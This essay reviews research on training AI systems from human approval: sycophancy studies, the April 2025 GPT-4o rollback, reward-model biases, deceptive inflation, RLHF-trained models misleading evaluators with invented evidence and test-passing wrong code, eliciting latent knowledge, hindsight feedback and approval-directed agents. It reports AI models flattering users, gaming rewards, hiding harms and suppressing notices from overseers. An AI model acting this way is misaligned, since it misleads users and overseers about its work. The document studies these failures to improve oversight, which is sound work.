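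The theorem limits what a developer can conclude from the clicks about what is good for the user, but not how accurately a model can predict them, because all four explanations predict the same clicks. Asking her doesn't fully avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I didn't mean to approve that," the developer has to assume that this statement is more reliable than the click. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*. This one is reasonable, but they note that people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

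### Modelling known mistakes

Under the theorem, developers can still make a few normative assumptions and infer the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for two common failings, false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They assumed that people discount a reward d steps away by dividing its value by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience.

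In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose the café is worth 6 to her, the doughnuts are worth 4, and k is 1. At the start, the doughnuts are four steps away, with a discounted value of 4/5 = 0.80, and the café is six steps away, with a discounted value of 6/7 = 0.86, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnuts have their full value of 4, while the café, now two steps away, has a discounted value of only 6/3 = 2. She therefore buys the doughnuts, even though she values the café more.

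The algorithm calculates how well each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error explains the observed route. In one test, someone chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, and the algorithm still gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier trips to the café, then asked them to explain similar routes. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

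These inferences depend on the researchers' assumptions about which mistakes are possible and how impatience works. The researchers also assumed that a person's true preference is the one without the discount for delay. Someone who thought that the choice people make at the shop door shows their true preference would draw the opposite conclusion from the same route. If the model omits the real cause, such as a long queue at the café, the algorithm has to attribute its effect to something else.

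People may also still be learning what suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone gradually improve at a task. Given an assumption about how the person improves, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring their preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

Permission prompts allow a simpler model of error. Suppose a user reads a prompt with probability h and otherwise approves it automatically. If w is the probability that she would approve after reading, then

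P(approve) = (1 − h) + hw

and therefore

w = (P(approve) − 1 + h) / h

In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these rates apply to ordinary users, who approve 97% of prompts, w is 82% when h is 17% and 40% when h is 5%. The correction is therefore too sensitive to h to be much use when people rarely read. It also requires a value judgment, because the developer can estimate h only from commands it has already decided users should refuse.

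### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, is the best-studied error that language models pick up from human judgments. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 choices people had made between two chatbot answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features and fitted a logistic regression to the choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

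The researchers then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they used the reward model from Claude 2's training to score a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception and answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

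Crowd workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five people judged each pair, which helps only if most people tend to be right. A majority of five is right 68% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of choosing correctly, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance, which is worse than using a single judge.

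Agreement isn't always a mistake, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model assess whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one:

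| Dataset and judges | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: people using the site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is therefore fairly weak overall, and in some datasets it is strongest where agreement is appropriate. It also depends on who the judges are and what the developer asks them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) suspect that people are more likely to reward agreement when they judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims fits this idea, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test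 it.

Direct experiments also suggest that people like being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated flattering answers higher, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person.

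### How training enlarges a small preference

A weak preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer trains another system on it. In the simplest version of Shapira and colleagues' analysis, every answer that agrees with a false belief has the same score, r₁, and every answer that corrects it has the score r₀. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

e^(β(r₁ − r₀))

where β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and judges choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.49. With β = 1, the model agrees 29% of the time after training. With β = 5, it agrees 74% of the time. If judges chose the agreeing answer only 38% of the time, the same strong training would reduce agreement to about 2%.

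To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Having a reward model pick the best answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on these questions and reduced it on the others.

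Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.49 would keep agreement at 20%. They proved that a penalty of the right size prevents the increase in agreement while changing the trained system as little as possible, but they didn't test it. The method requires software that can recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them. If that software misses subtle forms of agreement, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact, training may produce more of them.

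### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Such a preference can easily pass through testing, as OpenAI learned when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

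The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate reactions. The test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more and also do better in such a test.

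By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests look good.

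### Better judges, and help for judges

In this case, a few experts noticed something that users had missed. Careful judges are expensive, but a developer can use a small number of them to measure the errors in a large set of quick answers. If experts judge 300 of the actions that users rated and approve 12 percentage points fewer, the developer can lower the estimated approval rate by 12 points. But users appear to read plans much more carefully than commands, so the same correction won't suit every action. The developer would need enough expert judgments of each kind of action, and experts also make systematic errors.

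AI can also help ordinary judges notice more flaws. Sharma and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that people working with an AI critic reviewed code more thoroughly than people alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

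Neither experiment shows that such help corrects a preference for agreement. A critic trained on the same ratings may have learned the same preference, and would then make judges more confident in a flattering answer. A developer could check for this by planting flattering but false answers and comparing how often people accept them with and without the critic.

### Written criteria

Developers can avoid relying on users' reactions by having a language model judge answers against written criteria. This replaces the users' errors with those of whoever writes the criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate" users' views, and its criteria for social harmony included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections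 even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised one of 20 values or its opposite. The models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. For supportiveness alone, it reached 6 points.

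These values were not typical, because the researchers had picked them as likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Written criteria therefore don't necessarily cause the problem. A developer can also read them and delete a bad line, which is much easier than finding the equivalent of that line in a million thumbs-up ratings.

### Length and style

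People also tend to prefer long answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that developers had been getting from reward models. The reward models trained on StackExchange votes, described earlier, also relied on length at first.

A developer can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

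Here ℓ is the length of an answer, and γ measures how strongly length affects people's choices. After fitting both parts, the developer keeps the scores r and discards the length term. The same method works for headings, bullet points and other features of style. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) applied a related correction to an automatic ranking of chatbots. The ranking's correlation with the one from Chatbot Arena users rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But those users may favour long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed a human bias.

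The correction can also remove credit for detail that people are right to value. If an assistant lists every draft it deleted, its report is longer and more useful than one that says "Done". When useful answers are usually long, the formula may count their advantage as an effect of length and score the detailed report too low. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because people's choices alone don't show whether they wanted the detail or were merely impressed by the length. A developer could test this by padding some answers with empty sentences and checking whether people prefer the padded versions.

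### Biases inside reward models

The studies so far mostly compare whole answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for biases more systematically in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten openly available reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 entries for models built on Llama and 256,000 for models built on Gemma.

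Some of the results resemble human biases. Eight of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, much as people tend to like things they have seen often. This effect was still statistically significant in five models after the researchers accounted for the possibility that positive words are more common. The models also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, though on average this pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The researchers suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences between bad answers because developers normally ask people which answer is better, not which is worse. A permission classifier needs to be good at telling bad answers apart.

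Several models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The models probably learned to penalise these words along with the abuse because the two often appear together in text that raters reject. The raters' judgments may all have been reasonable. The error came from which examples they judged, so more careful raters would not have prevented it.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the visitors' ranking, but 0.55 with one another. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they could see pictures. Still, the models seem to have something in common that didn't come from these people.

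Part of a reward model's bias comes from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models built on Llama give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the researchers built reward models on both and trained them with the same human comparisons.

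Unlike the judges' own systematic errors, this kind of bias can shrink with more data. The difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed as the researchers used more comparisons, and largely disappeared at about 100,000. But reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of another developer's reward model after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because its training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

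A developer can look for inherited biases by building two approval predictors from different language models and training both on the same answers. If one gives deleting old drafts a 90% chance of approval and the other gives it 60%, the answers alone don't account for the difference. As with an ensemble, agreement between the predictors doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

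## Approval given without knowing the consequences

People can judge carefully and still approve a harmful action because they lack the relevant facts. Suppose an AI assistant tidies a project folder and reports that it has removed 40 outdated files. The user reads the report closely and approves. But the report doesn't mention that one of the files was the only copy of a signed contract. Correcting for haste or bias wouldn't help, since an ideally careful user would have approved too. A predictor trained on such verdicts learns to predict approval when a report mentions no problems, whatever happened to the files.

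### Inflated results and wasted effort

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when developers train an agent on feedback from someone who sees only part of what it did. The judge receives an observation o, such as the assistant's report, and forms a belief about what really happened. The researchers assume that she compares observations by the value she expects under that belief:

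apparent value(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

An agent's apparent value to a person is how good she expects the course of events to be for her, given what she has seen. Ordinary training on her feedback favours the agent with the highest apparent value, which may not be the one that is actually best for her.

In the folder example, suppose a tidy folder is worth 5 to the user, and a tidy folder without the contract is worth −20. If the assistant checks every file before deleting anything, the wait reduces the value to her by 0.5. Reading a full list of the deleted files reduces it by another 1.5. After a short report, she thinks there is a probability q that something important is gone, so the apparent value is 5 − 25q, minus 0.5 if she had to wait.

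| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value if q = 2% | Apparent value if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without checking, short report | −20 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Checks first, short report | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Checks first, full list | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A trusting user gives the best rating to the assistant that destroyed her contract. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best agent, the trained agent makes the judge overestimate its results by more on average, and its results look better to the judge. A suspicious user prefers the full list, an example of *overjustification*. The agent makes the judge underestimate its results less, but doing so leaves the user worse off. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

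In this example, the user never rates the best behaviour highest, however suspicious she is. She can tell it from the worst only by its slowness, so she always rates it 0.5 lower. More generally, Lang and colleagues proved that if training on apparent value produces the wrong agent, and the right agent doesn't look equally good, the wrong one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

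A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would rate it correctly on average, even without seeing its work. But training changes the agent's behavior. If she estimates a 2% chance that the agent skipped checking its work, that may be accurate for this month's version but far too low for the next, which has learned from her ratings that checking doesn't improve them.

### Approval and correctness after training

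Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether approval and correctness diverge when developers train models on human feedback in the usual way. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers paid both groups more for correct judgments.

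The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on the votes of Chatbot Arena users and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they simply rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had tested each program with an average of 2.4 easy inputs.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
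|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so approval became a less reliable sign of correctness. If half of the programs were correct and people accepted 80% of the correct ones, an accepted program would be correct 73% of the time before training and 63% afterwards.

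The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become lazier. Instead, training had made the models' errors harder to find. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people relied on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

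When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models are small and old by current standards, and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not apply to today's systems. But an ordinary user probably spends less than three minutes reading a deletion report, and she receives no bonus for finding the missing contract.

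### Modelling what the judge believes

A developer could interpret a judge's approval in light of what she thought had happened, instead of giving her more facts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about the illusion could conclude that people like grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

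In their theory, the judge cares about certain features of what happened, and each feature adds to or subtracts from her rating. The rating depends on the features she believes are present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

The developer works out the values from the user's ratings, then applies them to the features that are really present. For example, the user rates a clean deletion report at 5, believing that the folder is tidy and nothing is missing, so a tidy folder is worth 5. On another occasion, she sees a tidy folder but discovers that a contract is gone. She gives a rating of −20, so losing a contract must be worth −25. The first deletion also lost a contract, so the developer can now correct its rating from 5 to −20.

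For this to work, the developer has to know which features matter to the judge, which ones each action really had, and which ones the judge believed it had. The judge's beliefs must also vary enough to separate the values she places on different features, so she has to notice each kind of harm at least sometimes. If she never discovers a missing contract, her ratings fit a value of +25 for losing one just as well as −25. In Lang and Forré's example, a reviewer never detects security holes in code, so the reviewer's feedback is compatible with a reward for adding them. One example in which the reviewer notices a hole is enough to rule out that reward, even if other holes go unnoticed.

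Knowing the judge's beliefs exactly isn't always enough to find the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues tested four small cases in which a simulated judge compared agents that install software. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three cases, once by luck. In the fourth, the agent could suppress error messages. A successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed them, so her feedback gave no evidence that she would object to the suppression.

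If the developer knows that the contract is gone, a simpler remedy is to tell the user. Modelling her beliefs is more useful when she wouldn't recognise the problem even with all the evidence in front of her, as with a subtle security hole. But her beliefs are also hardest to know in such cases. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of the same model. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, which they haven't tested.

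For missing facts, they make the more practical suggestion that developers train the predictor on exactly what the judge saw and give it the complete record only when it rates new actions. A predictor trained on the full command log may learn that people approve of deleting contracts, because the log records the deletion and the user approved. A predictor trained only on the reports that users read would instead learn how users react when they know a contract is missing, provided some reports mention such a loss.

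### The human simulator

A more ambitious approach is to have the AI system supply the missing facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video people would like. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

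To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The developers could therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in cases that people can't follow.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* converts the system's own picture of the situation into terms that people understand. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and answers accordingly. If people are always right, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

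The two reporters give different answers when a person would be fooled. If the assistant's developers trained a reporter on users' answers to "Did this deletion remove anything irreplaceable?", a direct translator would report the lost contract, but a human simulator would answer no, because the user would conclude that from the clean report. An approval predictor is a human simulator by design, so it becomes dangerous when a developer uses it as a source of facts about the action.

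Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could think of a plausible story in which it fails. They don't claim that training would necessarily produce the human simulator. A developer who only needs a reporter that usually works could accept a weaker guarantee, but would still need some way to find out which kind of reporter training had produced.

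### Attempts to elicit what a model knows

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe proposals for getting training to produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator. One rewards a reporter whose answers depend on what is really happening. If two worlds produce identical videos but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, the human simulator must give the same answer in both, while the direct translator can give different ones. But sensitivity alone doesn't guarantee honesty, because a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant hidden detail.

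Other researchers have looked for correct answers in a model's internal activity. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method for answering yes-or-no questions from a model's internal representations, without using its written answers or any human labels. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes a later experiment by Mallen and Belrose on models that gave wrong answers whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on prompts without "Bob". The probes could then recover the correct answers on prompts with "Bob".

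However, such artificial errors may be easier to detect than errors from ordinary training. A probe had almost perfectly identified the faulty code written by a model that researchers had trained to sabotage programs. When Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the probe on their own programming model, it did hardly better than chance.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) avoids human labels by having the model label its own training data. The method searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. On three tasks, including judging which chatbot answers are better, training on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones, and better than training on crowd workers' labels. But *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain a feature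 that people can't detect and that is more prominent to the model than truth. One such feature could be what a typical person would believe, since labels for it can also be consistent and predictable.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it after deployment to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. In the folder example, a developer could label each verdict with what the user had seen, such as the report alone, a list of files or the files themselves. After deployment, the model would have to predict the verdict of someone who knows everything. Because no such person's verdicts are in the training data, the model might predict the verdict of someone only a little better informed than the users.

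Asking a model directly what it believes may work better than it used to. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from a large number of their responses and compared them with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred beliefs, but it was much less informative for weaker models. However, training on the verdicts of badly informed judges could weaken the link between what a model states and what it acts on. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem and point out that giving answers people would consider true is still a natural way for a trained agent to generalise.

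### Ratings after simulated consequences

Developers can also wait until the consequences are known, or simulate them, before asking for a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two estimates of how well things will turn out for a user after she talks to an AI system. The *foresight value* is what she expects, given her beliefs after the conversation. The *hindsight value* comes from a separate model of the world that doesn't take the conversation as input. The AI system can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic, but that doesn't affect the hindsight value.

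They tested this with a shopping chatbot. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three options or buys nothing. Only the chatbot has the list of features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice is worth 1.

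A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In the usual method, it judged immediately after the conversation. With hindsight simulation, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The results for a small Llama 2 chatbot, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1, were as follows:

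| Training feedback | Satisfaction | True value to customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After consequences simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would usually have been better off buying nothing.

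Two hundred people then each used one of two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Immediately after the conversation, users rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. After buyers learned what they had bought, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between them.

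Hindsight training didn't make the chatbots entirely open. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned a suitable model at $950 but not another at $770. The customer bought the $950 model and was satisfied, because the simulated hindsight showed whether the purchase met the requirement but included nothing about the alternatives.

### Hindsight approval as a training signal

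Judges with hindsight are better informed, but real hindsight takes time. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how far a judge who sees only the next N steps can misjudge the difference between two options. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the error is at most γ^(N+1) times the largest possible difference. With monthly steps and γ = 0.95, the limit is 90% of that difference after one month and 51% after a year. These are worst cases, but someone may not need a file such as a contract for two years.

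If one folder in a hundred holds an irreplaceable file and the assistant carelessly tidies 1,000 folders a week, users will have lost about 40 such files by the time the first ratings arrive after four weeks. Those ratings can improve the next version of the assistant but can't restore the lost files.

Simulation avoids the delay and the damage, and even a mediocre simulator can help. Suppose it predicts a lost contract with probability s when one is gone and with probability f when nothing is missing, and the user believes it. In the folder example, deleting without checking then gets an average rating of 5 − 25s, and checking first with a short report gets 4.5 − 25f. Checking is rated higher if s exceeds f by more than 2 percentage points. It is also rated higher than the full list, which gets 3, if f is below 6%. This may be why Liang and colleagues' smaller simulator did almost as well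 as the larger one.

The calculation fails if the assistant can influence the simulator. A simulator that treats the assistant's report as accurate would miss any losses the report conceals. The simulator also needs relevant facts. In the shopping experiment, a list of features determined whether a purchase was suitable, but no such list shows which files in a user's folder are irreplaceable. Without the information that the contract is the only copy, the simulator will predict that the user will be satisfied.

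Real consequences can mislead judges too. If a thief has replaced the diamond with a good fake, someone who looks at the camera a year later will still approve. Hindsight helps only with harms that eventually become visible, and training on it rewards an agent for hiding them longer. Some researchers prefer foresight approval for a related reason. One such method, MONA, aims to remove the incentive for long plans that the judge doesn't understand.

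If an action can be made reversible, developers can get real hindsight without the damage. The assistant could archive old files for a year instead of deleting them, and record which ones the user retrieves. If she comes back for the contract, the developer learns, while the file still exists, that deleting it would have been a mistake. The record would miss files she needs after the year is up or never realises are gone. Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed this way, so the user has to judge these actions beforehand, and the value of her judgment depends on how much the assistant tells her.

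## Choosing and training actions by predicted approval

Mistakes in an approval predictor matter more when the predictor is used to choose an agent's actions or reward them in training than when it only screens proposed actions. This is because choosing and training lead the agent to compare many possible actions and favour the one with the highest score, which may be the one the predictor overrates most.

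### TAMER

The simplest agent of this kind uses TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, which predicts a trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each piece of feedback, H, the software corrects its prediction ĥ(s, a) for that situation and action in proportion to the error, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* gives as

error = H − ĥ(s, a)

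Suppose an assistant predicts approval of +0.2 for deleting the old drafts, +0.7 for archiving them and −0.1 for leaving them alone. It archives them because that has the highest predicted approval. If the user responds with −1, the error is −1.7, and a model that corrects a tenth of each error lowers its prediction for archiving to +0.53.

TAMER accounts for the trainer's delay with a probability distribution over possible delays, according to *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019). If every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely and the agent acts every 0.2 seconds, three earlier actions each get a third of the credit.

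TAMER ignores any praise the agent might earn later, because a trainer who likes where a move leads will praise the move itself. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the same reason for having agents maximise approval one step at a time.

The 2019 paper modifies TAMER so that the agent maximises the total praise it expects to receive. This lets the agent plan ahead, but it can also reward taking longer than necessary. If a trainer gives +1 for every sensible step, a ten-step route earns 10 and a five-step route only 5.

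### Christiano's case for approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, also takes the action with the highest predicted rating, but it predicts the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought. Hugh rarely has to do this thinking, so he can oversee many agents at once. His hypothetical ratings can also cover much smaller decisions than a person would normally judge. In the Arbital version of the proposal, Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves. If the program makes billions of such choices and Hugh would endorse each one, it could play far better than he does.

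Christiano's main argument is that mistakes in such a system tend to stay small. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes careless, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may have a reason to hide the mistake, because a correction would stop it from achieving that goal. For example, an assistant with the goal of keeping the number of files low has a reason to delete the user's drafts and to stop her from restoring them. An approval-directed assistant with an overly lenient predictor might also delete the drafts, but it wouldn't stop her from restoring them unless it also predicted that she would approve of that.

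For the same reason, Arthur has no goal of his own to defend. If Hugh would approve of a change to how Arthur makes decisions, Arthur makes the change. Designers therefore don't have to settle every question in advance, and Arthur can search for flaws in his own design if Hugh wants him to.

Arthur could also advise Hugh while Hugh rates actions, or oversee a more powerful successor. Christiano hoped that developers could start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together. This depends on the early overseers recognising which changes are improvements, since their mistakes could carry over into every later version.

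The timing of the judgment matters too. Suppose the assistant could turn off the notices that show the user which files it has deleted. An assistant that maximises the user's later ratings might expect an average of 0.95 with the notices off and 0.80 with them on, so it turns them off. An approval-directed assistant predicts how much she would approve of turning them off, given what she wants now. If that prediction is 0.05, it leaves them on.

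### Objections to the proposal

To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need to reason towards a goal. If he runs a calculation because he expects it to improve his predictions, he is pursuing accurate prediction as a goal. Christiano replies that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed as well, so that he runs a calculation only because Hugh would approve of it. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because at the lowest level a program follows its instructions.

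Christiano added that such an agent wouldn't search for actions that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search. But the agent would still need a predictor to choose its internal steps, and that predictor could be wrong too. Christiano called this probably the most important question for further research, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

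A second problem is that a predictor may be accurate on its training data and wrong elsewhere. Christiano conceded in the original proposal that an agent selected for high approval in tests might not seek approval in general, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but did not make them reliably pursue it. At the time, he thought that searching blindly for agents that behave well would probably not produce approval-directed ones, though he later became more optimistic.

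Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can train an AI only where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous situations that differ greatly from its training. In a reply that year, Christiano agreed that developers might get only one chance with a sufficiently powerful system, but argued that they could still learn from the failures of weaker ones. They disagree partly about whether the failures of weaker systems would resemble those of more powerful ones. The failures would probably be similar for an assistant that tidies folders, because developers can try it on thousands of folders with backups.

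The third objection is that Hugh's judgment limits Arthur, as in the chess example. Arthur won't carry out a brilliant plan if Hugh wouldn't understand it even after hours of study. However, David Lindner of Google DeepMind told Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that he finds research proposals much easier to evaluate than to write. An agent that followed his judgment might therefore do better research than he does, but it would still miss ideas whose value he couldn't see.

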